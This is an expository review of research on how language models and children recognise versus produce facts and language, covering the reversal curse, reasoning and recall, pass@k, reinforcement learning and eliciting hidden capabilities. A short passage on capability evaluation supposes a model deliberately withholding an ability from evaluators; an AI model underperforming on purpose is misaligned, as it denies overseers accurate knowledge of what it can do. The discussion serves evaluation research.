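The multiple-choice questions do compare recognising a fact with producing it, and they suggest that models have trouble with reverse questions only when they must produce the answer. Earlier research had found that a model which learns "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B, a problem known as the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues found it in nearly all of the models they tested. GPT-5, for example, passed 82.9% of questions in the article's order but 74% of reverse questions. When the models had options to choose from, nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both.

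Calderon and colleagues argue that the models must have learned the connection in both directions, since they can recognise the answer to a reverse question. On this view, the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

Another explanation is that the options turn a reverse question into a forward one. When the options for "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" include Oasis, the model can start from Oasis and retrieve where the band first played, which is the direction it learned. It then only has to match the result to the question. A person who has memorised a French-English word list in one direction can do the same on a multiple-choice test in the other. If the model works this way, a correct answer would be little evidence of whether it could name the band without the options.

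Thinking reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2. This fits either account, because a model that writes down several candidate bands can check each in the forward direction.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Someone who has forgotten a colleague's name may remember it after a minute. Writing more text can also help a language model recall a single fact, though the reason is less obvious because there is nothing to work out. In the models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly known, compared with at most about 20% of the facts that weren't encoded. The models' repeated answers also became more consistent, which suggests that thinking did not mainly produce a wider variety of guesses.

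Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models that can answer with thinking turned on or off. Thinking raised the chance that at least one of up to 100 answers was right, and in one case nearly doubled it. Thinking helped no more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, though few questions needed several steps.

They then replaced the thinking of one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original text. Accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model benefited from the extra length, presumably because it does more computation before answering. The benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens on the first set and then declined.

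The content of the thinking mattered as well. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking turned off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length. With thinking turned off, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly answered Birendra after listing the kings in order, and also when it was given the list without the tenth entry. The earlier kings seem to have served as hints that the model had produced itself.

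With its normal thinking, the model got 27.9% and 56.9% right on single attempts, only slightly more than with the repeated sentence. The content of the thinking seems to have mattered more for getting at least one right answer in many attempts. On that measure, a short list of facts provided most of the benefit of thinking.

A model can also mention false facts that lead it to a wrong answer. On the first set of questions, the model's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts it had mentioned were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both kinds of error, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

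### Judging language and producing it

The findings about never-written answers, encoding and thinking all concern facts, nearly always ones with a short answer such as a name or a date. A model that can't recall who wrote a novel has failed to retrieve one item, but one that can't write a working program may lack any of several abilities, which a hint may not supply. The work on grammar, number puzzles and classifying requests goes beyond facts, but those tasks are also brief.

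*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared how well 14 models judge language with how well they produce it. The study covered three skills and tested both roles on the same material. Many models judged language better than they produced it, but the two roles were not equally demanding.

One task used questions that contain a false assumption, such as how old the present king of France is. A good speaker should reject the assumption. On one German dataset, Mistral-7B did this in 10% of cases, Llama-8B in 21% and GPT-4o in 38%. As judges, they correctly labelled 38%, 43% and 63% of responses. But the judges were told what the false assumption was and given guidelines for labelling the response, while the speakers had to notice the assumption themselves, which is a large part of the skill. On the other dataset, GPT-4o did slightly better as a speaker than as a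 judge.

In a logic task, speakers had to supply a colour that completed a valid conclusion, and judges had to say whether a conclusion followed. Guessing would give a judge a score of about 50%, so Llama-8B's scores of 3% as a speaker and 51% as a judge do not show a receptive advantage. Apart from GPT-5, which was perfect in both roles, no model scored above 56% as a judge. Formatting also lowered some speakers' scores. Qwen-3-14B got zero because none of its answers were in a form that the scoring program could read.

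The fairest comparison was a German task that tested rules about small words, such as saying "the sun" rather than "a sun" because there is only one. Each model acted as a speaker, choosing between two given words, and as a judge, deciding whether a finished sentence was appropriate. Guessing would give 50% in either role. Ten of the 14 models did better as judges, and Qwen-3-14B got 98% right as a judge but 42% as a speaker. This is evidence of a gap between judging and choosing words, but not between recognition and recall, because the speakers could see both words.

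Models were no more likely to choose the right word for a sentence they had judged correctly than for one they had misjudged. GPT-4o chose the right word for 64% of the items it had judged correctly and for all of those it had misjudged. This may be because the models did well on different items in the two tasks. Many tended to choose "a" whether or not it was right, so they chose well where "a" was needed and badly where "the" was, but they were best at judging sentences that needed "the". GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but judged correctly only 86% and 82% of the time.

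## When production runs ahead of understanding

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse of the usual gap, choosing German words better than they judged them. Children show reversals too, mostly in grammar. A three-year-old can use a piece of grammar correctly in her own speech and still do no better than chance at interpreting it in someone else's.

### Turkish verb endings

About a quarter of the world's languages have grammatical markers for how a speaker knows something. In Turkish, past-tense verbs take one of two endings, -dı or -mış, whose vowels vary from word to word. "Çocuk geldi" and "Çocuk gelmiş" both mean that the boy came, but the first means that the speaker saw it and the second that the speaker inferred it or heard it from somebody else.

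In *Production–comprehension asymmetries and the acquisition of evidential morphology*, Ünal and Papafragou (2016) tested children's use of these endings with a puppet theatre. A puppet did something either in view or behind a closed curtain. When the curtain was closed, the child saw only the before and after, such as a limp balloon and then an inflated one. The child then said what the puppet had done.

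In the comprehension test, other children watched two videos of the same event, one with the curtain open throughout and one with it closed in the middle. An experimenter described one of the videos using one of the endings and asked the children which video it was. In a simpler version, a third group watched one video, heard two puppets describe it with different endings, and picked the puppet that "said it better".

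The table averages the results for seen and inferred events. Guessing would give about 50% in every column, because there were only two endings or two videos to choose from.

| Age | Using the right ending | Matching a sentence to a video | Picking the better sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 92% | 50% | 58% |
| 4 | 86% | 52% | 58% |
| 5 to 6 | 86% | 61% | 52% |
| Adults | 95% | 91% | 91% |

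None of the children's comprehension scores differed reliably from chance. When the sentences differed in the name of an object, such as "giraffe" or "duck", the same children were right 87% to 98% of the time, so they understood the task. Each age group had only 10 to 13 children, so the study could have missed a slight understanding of the endings. But the children scored at least 25 points higher on using the endings than on understanding them, and the small groups can't explain a gap that large.

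Each task had two alternatives, so the number of alternatives can't explain this gap. Ünal and Papafragou propose that a speaker only has to report how she knows something, whereas a listener has to think about how somebody else knows it. In a last experiment, they left out the verb endings and asked children to reason about evidence directly. The children had trouble when the evidence was somebody else's, but not when it was their own. So children may know what the endings mean but lack a more general ability to reason about other people's evidence, which the comprehension tests also require.

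Children might still make some use of the endings they hear. *Children's understanding of source reliability and knowledge generalizability from grammatical cues* cites research in which children trusted speakers who reported direct experience more than those who reported hearsay.

### Word order and pronouns

In English and Dutch, word order shows who is doing what to whom. *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions* describes an experiment by Chapman and Miller in which English-speaking children aged 20 to 32 months acted out sentences with toys. When they heard "The boat is pulling the girl", they were right only about half the time, and their mistake was to make the girl pull the boat. When they described such events, they put the words in the right order more than 80% of the time.

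The Dutch study used the same 16 sentences to test comprehension and production. Children heard a sentence and pointed to one of two animated pictures, and they described a picture to a hand puppet with its eyes closed. Three-year-olds understood 70% of the sentences and used the right word order in 92% of their own. The two-year-olds' production scores are much less reliable, because only five of the 15 said enough to be scored, and those five may have been the most advanced speakers.

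The results depended on which of the two things was alive:

| Example | Understood, age 2 | Understood, age 3 | Said correctly, age 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dog is pushing the bus | 72% | 79% | 96% |
| The cow is pushing the dog | 40% | 73% | 93% |
| The bus is pushing the car | 54% | 71% | 88% |
| The car is pushing the cow | 48% | 54% | 92% |

Pronouns are another example. Children say "him" and "her" from the age of two or three but usually don't understand them as adults do before six, according to *The Development of Temporal Concepts*. When younger children hear "Ernie washed him" and Ernie and Bert are both present, they typically think Ernie washed himself. They understand "Ernie washed himself" correctly, and they don't confuse "him" and "himself" when speaking.

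Ünal and Papafragou also cite an experiment in which the same four- and five-year-olds both spoke and listened. When there were two frogs, the children would say "the one on the napkin" to make clear which they meant. But when somebody told them to "put the frog on the napkin into the box", they thought the frog should go on the napkin.

### One grammar, two sets of alternatives

If a child has a single grammar, it seems odd that she would follow it when speaking but break it when listening, or the other way round. *On the Comprehension/Production Dilemma in Child Language* (Smolensky, 1996) proposed a solution to this problem for the usual case, in which children understand more than they say. A child may understand "cat" but pronounce it something like "ta". Some children say "puggle" for "puddle" but "puddle" for "puzzle", which shows that they can pronounce "puddle", so difficulty with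 the sounds isn't a sufficient explanation.

Smolensky used Optimality Theory, in which a grammar is a ranked list of preferences. Among the possible forms, the one that best satisfies the highest-ranked preference wins, and lower preferences only break ties. Suppose the child's first preference is for simple syllables and her second is for pronunciations close to the word in her memory. When she wants to say "cat", the word in memory is fixed and the possible pronunciations compete. "Ta" wins because it is simpler than "cat".

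When she hears "cat", the sound is given, and she has to choose among the words it might stand for. All of them have the same sound, so the preference for simple syllables can't separate them. She relies on the second preference instead and correctly matches the sound to "cat".

Petra Hendriks, a co-author of the Dutch study, used the same idea to explain reversals. Adults' first preference is for the subject to come before the object. A young child may instead give priority to a preference for living subjects and lifeless objects. This table shows how both accounts work:

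| What the child does | What is given | What competes | First preference | Second preference | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says "cat" | The word in memory | "cat" and "ta" | Favours "ta" | Not needed | Wrong |
| Hears "cat" | The sound | Words it might stand for | Tie | Favours "cat" | Right |
| Says "The car is pushing the cow" | The meaning | The two word orders | Tie | Favours car first | Right |
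| Hears "The car is pushing the cow" | The words | The two meanings | Favours the cow pushing | Not needed | Wrong |

The third row is a tie because the car does the pushing whichever word the child says first, so a preference about who does the pushing can't help her choose between two descriptions of the same event. In these accounts, the result depends on which alternatives compete, not on how many there are.

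Pronouns need a slightly different explanation. An adult who hears "Ernie washed him" can reason that a speaker who meant Ernie would have said "himself". Hendriks and others suggest that young children have trouble considering what the speaker could have said instead.

The three-year-olds' results fit the word-order account fairly well, since they did worst on sentences such as "The car is pushing the cow", where the two preferences conflict. The two-year-olds' results are harder to explain. When a cow pushes a dog, both are alive, so these children should have relied on word order, but they got only 40% of such sentences right. Children also produced the right order more often when the subject was alive, although a preference about meanings should not affect production. A strict ranking is probably too simple, even if listeners and speakers do compare different things.

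Smolensky's account also drew early criticism, including a direct response from Reiss and Hale in *The Comprehension/Production Dilemma in Child Language*. An alternative is that a young child's grammar already resembles an adult's, but she has difficulty using it when she speaks.

### Hard comprehension tests

Some researchers attribute the reversals to the tests. Acting out a sentence with toys requires a child to remember the sentence, find the toys and plan the movements, and she may instead do whatever she likes doing with a toy boat and a toy girl. Production tests could also overstate her ability if she is repeating memorised phrases. *Examining children's sensitivity to morphologically-marked focus in the comprehension of question sentences* describes a similar debate over how children use grammar to emphasise part of a sentence. One side argues that children have a "full competence"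 that comprehension tests can mask, and the other that they have only a "partial competence".

Children sometimes show much more understanding when the test is easier. English-speaking children add the -s in "she runs" by the age of two or three, but they can't reliably use it to tell whether a subject is singular or plural until after five. Yet 19-month-olds are sensitive to the ending in an experiment that measures only head turns. This closes only part of the gap, because noticing that an ending is wrong is less demanding than using it to work out a meaning. Young children also accept "Some elephants have trunks", even though they don't say "some" themselves when "all" would be right. They do better when the test doesn't ask them to judge a sentence.

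But Ünal and Papafragou simplified their comprehension test twice, and the children still didn't respond to the endings. The Dutch study also included a test in which children only had to watch the pictures. On average, they never spent more than about 60% of the time looking at the correct picture, whereas adults in the pointing task reached nearly 80%. Three-year-olds can find such a task boring, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. It is harder to rule out that the Dutch children were copying a pattern when they spoke, because they had just heard sentences of the same form in the looking test. However, the pictures gave no clue to the word order. While describing them, the children looked first at whoever was doing the pushing or pulling and then at the other one, as adults do.

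Children do know something about word order before they are two. When 17-month-olds learning English heard "Where is Cookie Monster washing Big Bird?", they looked longer at the video that matched. Difficult tests probably account for some reversals and exaggerate others, but they don't easily explain the Turkish results.

### The generative AI paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that generative models can produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. The main evidence came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote answers for 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions, and also tried to pick the right answer from several options. At least one model beat humans at writing but did worse than them at picking on ten of the 13 sets, and both models did so on seven.

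One could easily take this to mean that GPT-4 was better at writing answers than at picking them, but the hypothesis compares models with people. It predicts that a person who writes as well as a model will understand considerably more than the model does. These invented scores would support it:

| | Writing | Picking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 80% | 95% |
| Model | 85% | 88% |

The model is better than the person at writing and worse at picking, even though it picks better than it writes. In the study's image tests, the models that picked images similarly did worse than humans but scored higher than the model that generated images. Different models did the two tasks, so these results can't show that any one model was better at generating images than at picking them.

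The human comparison is also rather loose. For the human writing score, crowd workers rated answers supplied with the tasks, not answers written by the people who took the picking test. In another experiment, models answered questions about texts they had just written. GPT-4 wrote about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. The study assumed that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but didn't test this.

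GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were about something else, and 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. Humans did well with both. GPT-4's ability to write summaries was the same in both cases, since writing a summary doesn't involve comparing it with a deliberately misleading version. Whether GPT-4 seemed better at picking or at writing therefore depended on how misleading the test's designers made the wrong summaries.

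GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now very old models. The distinction between a model's own two scores and its profile relative to humans still matters, because later research on newer models has raised the same issue.

### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, and will also define the word wrongly. We can therefore usually trust someone who defines the word correctly to recognise a haiku. A model has potemkin understanding if it correctly answers the questions that would demonstrate understanding in a person but still misinterprets the concept.

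The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to classify examples, write its own under certain constraints, and edit examples.

Mancoridis and colleagues reported failure rates of 55% for classifying, 40% for writing and 40% for editing. However, they doubled the classification errors because a guess would be right half the time. The models actually misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, so their raw score was higher for classifying (about 72.5%) than for writing (60%). Doubling the errors, which has the same effect as the correction for blind guessing in vocabulary tests, lowers the classification score to 45%, below the score for writing.

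The correction is reasonable, but the two tasks weren't matched. The examples to classify included competition poems and Reddit posts that experts had labelled for psychological biases, and some may have been hard to classify. The models had more freedom when they wrote their own. Mancoridis and colleagues' first illustration also shows the usual pattern, with understanding ahead of production. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

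In a more direct test, each model wrote something meant to be, or not to be, an example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was one. The judgment contradicted the model's intent about 32% of the time for GPT-4o and 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering. A contradiction doesn't show whether the model made the error in writing or in judging. The lower rates do show that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 less often made an error in one task without making a matching error in the other.

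They did worse when they had to write new questions, answer them either correctly or with a deliberate mistake, and then grade the answers. On this test, o3-mini's doubled error rate was 66%, slightly worse than the 62% average. Longer reasoning therefore didn't remove every inconsistency between the answers models produced and the grades they gave, though all of these models are now well behind the best.

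The wording of a question can also create or remove a difference between production and interpretation. When people continue a story after "John praised Bill", they tend to mention Bill next. If the next sentence already begins with "He", they are more likely to think of John than they are when choosing whom to mention. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, looked for this pattern in four models, using four kinds of prompt. They found it in only six of the 16 combinations, and in one of those it was about as strong as in people. The pattern is a difference in preferences rather than knowledge, since neither choice is wrong. Still, testing a model with only one prompt could easily have been misleading about whether it has this pattern.

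### Models trained on speech to children

*Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2026) compares small language models trained on about ten million words each, roughly what a child hears between the ages of two and five. One model learned from what adults say to children and another from educational web pages. To test production, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, such as "I like to play with my", and had another language model judge whether the completed sentences were acceptable. To test comprehension, they checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

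| Training text | Acceptable endings, children's sentences | Acceptable endings, web sentences | Grammar test, many topics | Grammar test, agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech to children | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 58.6% |
| Web pages | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 91.0% |
| Web pages, short sentences only | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 52.9% |

The model trained on speech to children completed sentences much better than the one trained on web pages, even when the sentences came from the web, but it did worse on the grammar tests. This reversal between the two models doesn't establish that either one produces language better than it understands it, because guessing gives 50% on the grammar tests and there is no comparable figure for sentence completion.

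A model can also do better on the production test by writing simple sentences. "I like to play with my toys" counts as acceptable, just as a far more complex sentence would, but it has fewer places to go wrong. The model trained on web pages wrote sentences of 15 to 20 words. Training on short web sentences closed most of the gap when the sentences to complete came from the web, but only about a third of it when they came from children. Sentence length is probably only part of the explanation. Speech to children is also repetitive and has a small vocabulary, and Bunzeck and Zarrieß couldn't separate the effects of these features.

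The models had no such freedom in the grammar tests, because the researchers had chosen the sentences. Speakers can often avoid what they find difficult, but listeners have to deal with whatever someone else says. This may help explain why GPT-4 could write a good summary but failed to pick one out from carefully made foils. It explains less about the Dutch children, who had to describe the same events they had failed to understand.

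Those children, along with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which handled the same German material in both roles, are among the clearest evidence that failing to recognise correct work does not prove an inability to produce it. Both cases involve only single words and short sentences, so they don't show how often a model would write a correct program or laboratory protocol that it would fail to recognise. But an evaluator who wants to rule out the ability to write one has to test it directly.

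## Whether an unproduced ability is hidden, hard to reach or missing

Suppose an evaluator asks a model directly for a program and gets one that doesn't work. The model may lack the ability, or it may have it but succeed in only a few attempts out of a thousand. It may need a better prompt, a tool or more time to think, or it may be withholding the ability. The failed program looks much the same in each case. But someone who keeps asking will eventually get a working program from a model that succeeds twice in a thousand attempts, while a model that lacks the ability would need further training first.

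### When a model counts as able

Philosophers often analyse abilities conditionally. In the simplest version, saying that a person can swim means that she would swim if she tried. In a version for AI systems, a system can do something if, under at least some conditions, it would reliably succeed when trying to.

Here, a model is "trying" to multiply if multiplication explains its output better than anything else does. This implies nothing about the model's mind. An evaluator can check it by changing the question. If a model that answers 408 to 17 × 24 is trying to multiply, its answer should change when 24 becomes 25 and stay the same when the question asks for "the product of 17 and 24". A model that answers 408 to every question isn't trying to multiply, even when 408 is right.

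On this analysis, a model that needs a better prompt already had the ability, because the definition requires success only under some conditions. Worked examples may get the model to attempt the right task, and asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of succeeding at that task. It is less clear whether a model that looks up a fact has the ability itself, because that depends on whether we count the search engine as part of the model.

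A model that succeeds twice in a thousand attempts isn't reliable, so on this analysis it lacks the ability. But a larger system that collects a thousand of the model's attempts and tests each one might be reliable. The analysis also sets no threshold for "reliably", and one success at a dangerous task may be too many.

An ability is absent if the model wouldn't reliably show it under any conditions. Nobody can try every prompt, so an evaluator can only infer absence from a search that found nothing.

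A model that withholds an ability still has it, because it would succeed if it tried. Infants do not normally stay silent strategically, so researchers who study children seldom have to consider withholding as an explanation.

The analysis has a well-known weakness. A woman with a severe phobia of spiders might succeed in picking one up if she tried, but be unable to bring herself to try. It seems odd to say she can do it. The same problem arises for a model that never attempts a certain task, whatever the prompt.

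### Abilities that surface once in many tries

A model with probability *p* of solving a problem in one try has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent tries. If *p* = 0.002, that chance is about 18% in 100 tries and 86% in 1,000. Researchers call the average of this chance over a set of problems pass@*k*, so pass@1 is the ordinary score on a single try.

Two models with the same pass@1 can perform very differently when given more tries. One might always solve ten problems out of a hundred and never solve the rest. The other might have a 10% chance on every problem. Both score 10% on a single try, but with 100 tries per problem, the first still solves only 10% of the problems, while the second solves almost all of them at least once.

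Even many failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per try will fail all 256 tries about 8% of the time. Repeated sampling also misses knowledge that never reaches the output, such as the answers that only a probe ranked first.

Successes can mislead too, because a model given many tries may guess the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random 1,024 times on each problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. Random guessing is much less likely to produce a computer program that passes a full set of tests.

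### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers improve models' reasoning partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives models new abilities or only makes them more likely to use solutions they could already find.

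*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single try, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart in 128 tries. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve nearly every problem that the trained one solved.

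We would expect these results if training mostly shifts probability towards solutions that the model already finds occasionally. Guessing doesn't seem to explain them. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the AIME problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution was valid.

They also tested distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model clearly beat the original at every number of tries, which suggests that the comparison can detect new abilities.

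Four studies from 2026 made similar comparisons. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with one billion parameters through 13 stages of training on school arithmetic problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a model with 14 billion. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models in the ordinary way and also with some help from a stronger model. In Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, the model Mathstral-7B saw each training problem next to a smaller model's wrong solution to a different problem. The table shows how the scores with many tries changed, compared with the original models:

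| Experiment | Tries per problem | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bangera and Gupta | 256 | +2.4 |
| *What Broke & Why* | 64 | −3.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, ordinary training | 256 | −0.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, with help from a stronger model | 256 | +9.8 |
| Deng, AIME 2025 | 1,024 | +14.2 |
| Deng, AIME 2026 | 1,024 | +9.0 |

Bangera and Gupta conclude that training added no new knowledge, because the original model already solved 94.5% of the problems in 256 tries. But that left few problems on which a new ability could show. Better evidence for their view is that probes detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at every stage of training. The drop in score in *What Broke & Why*, from 0.667 to 0.633, could come from a single problem, since 20 and 19 correct answers out of 30 would give those scores.

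Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling score with many tries doesn't show that a model learned nothing. If a model solves a problem in one try out of eight, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 1 in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't raise the model's score with 256 tries (pass@256), but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which can make it lose rare successes on other problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised the single-try score from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

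Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the original model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. The original model could probably already solve some of the newly solvable problems on rare tries, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per try fails all 256 tries about 60% of the time. In a second, more persuasive experiment, they trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight tries, and pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

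Cai and colleagues explain that many versions of reinforcement learning compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model gets no signal about what to change. To address this, they had a stronger model write solutions to 20 hard problems in each of three rounds, and then continued with reinforcement learning. The large gain shows that training can extend what a model solves, but not that reinforcement learning did so alone, because the written solutions are a small amount of distillation.

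Deng's result is harder to explain that way, because the model saw only wrong solutions to unrelated problems. On 13 of the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, the original model never succeeded and the trained one sometimes did, while the reverse happened on two. But the original model's scores with 1,024 tries were 58% and 63%, no better than the 64% that random guessing would give, and the trained model's scores of 73% and 72% were only moderately better. The largest gain on a single problem was from 0% to 100%, but a model with a 0.5% chance of success on each try has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. On AIME 2024, the trained model did slightly worse than the original. The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning never widens the range of problems a model can solve, but a weaker one than the headline gains suggest.

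Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models can build new abilities out of smaller steps they can already do. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 99%, it solves the problem 90% of the time. None of the steps is new to the model, but on the conditional analysis it has gained an ability, because it is now reliable. Before training, someone who checked 1,000 of the model's attempts would have had a 62% chance of finding a solution.

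It remains unclear whether reinforcement learning can teach completely new skills, according to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026). A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that the effect depends on how close the original model is to solving the task. Training makes success more frequent on tasks the model can already solve, and may produce something new on tasks at the limit of its ability. Most of these results fit that account, but all of the models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the experiments are weak evidence about the much larger training runs of leading developers.

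### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach

Some abilities may not appear no matter how often someone repeats the same prompt. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a small image generator. They trained it on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested whether it could draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training data.

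With ordinary prompts, the model could do this after about 8,000 training steps in some of the five training runs, but never in others. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on copies of the model saved earlier in training. In one, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, asking for a stronger blue than any in the training pictures. In the other, they adjusted the model's internal activations in the direction that represented blue. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

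The same adjustments to the activations failed before about 6,000 steps, so the model must have learned something by then that made them work, and the adjustments did not supply the ability on their own. The model apparently still lacked a connection between the prompt and the ability. When the researchers put the finished model's prompt-reading part into copies saved earlier in training, copies from about 6,000 steps onward also drew small blue circles.

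The problem was worse in another version, where the researchers removed the word "red" from half of the captions for red triangles. The model then tended to treat redness as part of being a triangle. Ordinary prompts for a blue triangle still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while exaggerating the colour worked in every run after about 1,000 steps.

They found a similar gap with photographs of celebrities. After two million training steps, the model still couldn't draw a woman in a hat when prompted, but it could when they adjusted its activations. These results show that an ability can exist before ordinary prompts reveal it. However, they come from image generators with very simple prompts, and mostly from tests with coloured shapes, so they don't show how often this happens in large language models.

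### Eliciting and teaching

If no prompt works, an evaluator can train the model further. If the model then succeeds, the training may have elicited an ability it already had or taught it a new one. A model that needs only a little training poses a different risk from one that needs extensive training, because almost anyone with access to its parameters could do a little training.

One clue is how little training suffices. *LIMO* (2025) argues that a few hundred examples can bring out complex mathematical reasoning when a model already has the necessary knowledge. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions from the model DeepSeek R1 were enough to give a model with 32 billion parameters much of the benefit of reasoning training. The same method produced small gains or even losses in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It is hard to see how 29 solutions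 could teach reasoning from scratch, and if they could, the smaller models should have benefited more than they did. (Larger models may also simply learn faster from few examples.)

Another clue to whether an ability is hidden or missing is how much of the model has to change to produce it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between an untrained model and a fully trained one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, about 400 letters of plain text. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of the model.

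Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turned this intuition into a measure. Before training on each example, the model predicts the right answer. The less probable it considers that answer, the more bits it would take to send the answer to somebody with an identical copy of the model. Excess description length, or EDL, adds up these costs and subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost with the finished model:

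EDL = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here *c*ᵢ is the model's loss on the *i*th answer just before it trains on that answer, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the finished model's average loss per answer on new examples.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.1, after training on 1,000 examples each. The first stays at 2 bits for five examples and then drops straight to 0.1, so its EDL is 5 × 1.9, or 9.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its average loss is 1.05 bits and its EDL is 1,000 × 0.95, or 950 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the second model had to absorb a hundred times as much information. If the training answers were random, neither model could learn anything useful for new examples, and the EDL would be about zero however long they trained.

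Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily with more examples when training elicits an ability, and to rise at first when training teaches one. In one experiment, they first taught a model multiplication in ordinary notation. Training it on a related task then looked like eliciting instead of teaching, and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is better evidence than a comparison of different tasks, because the researchers knew what knowledge they had added. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, found that a few bits in a single example can often elicit a large share of a model's best performance.

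A low EDL still doesn't prove that the ability was there before. The model may have learned a simple new rule. It may also have learned only the format of the answers, which is why Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring just the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training method, and it was developed for training on examples with known answers, so it can't yet settle the dispute about reinforcement learning. For someone worried about misuse, the difference between an old ability and a very easily learned one may not matter much, because either can be obtained with little effort.

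### Turning understanding into production

Language teachers have a similar question about words that learners know only from reading. In *Receptive and Productive Vocabulary Learning*, Webb (2005) had Japanese students of English learn new words either by reading each word in three sentences with an explanation of its meaning or by writing their own sentence with it. He then gave ten tests for each word, one receptive and one productive for each of five kinds of knowledge, such as spelling and meaning.

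Reading worked better when both tasks took the same amount of time, but writing worked better when students had as long as each task needed, which was longer for writing. Half of the tests tested production, so reading could hardly have worked better in the first case if it had given students no productive knowledge. Receptive study therefore seems to provide some productive knowledge without practice in production, although students who can spare the time are better off writing.

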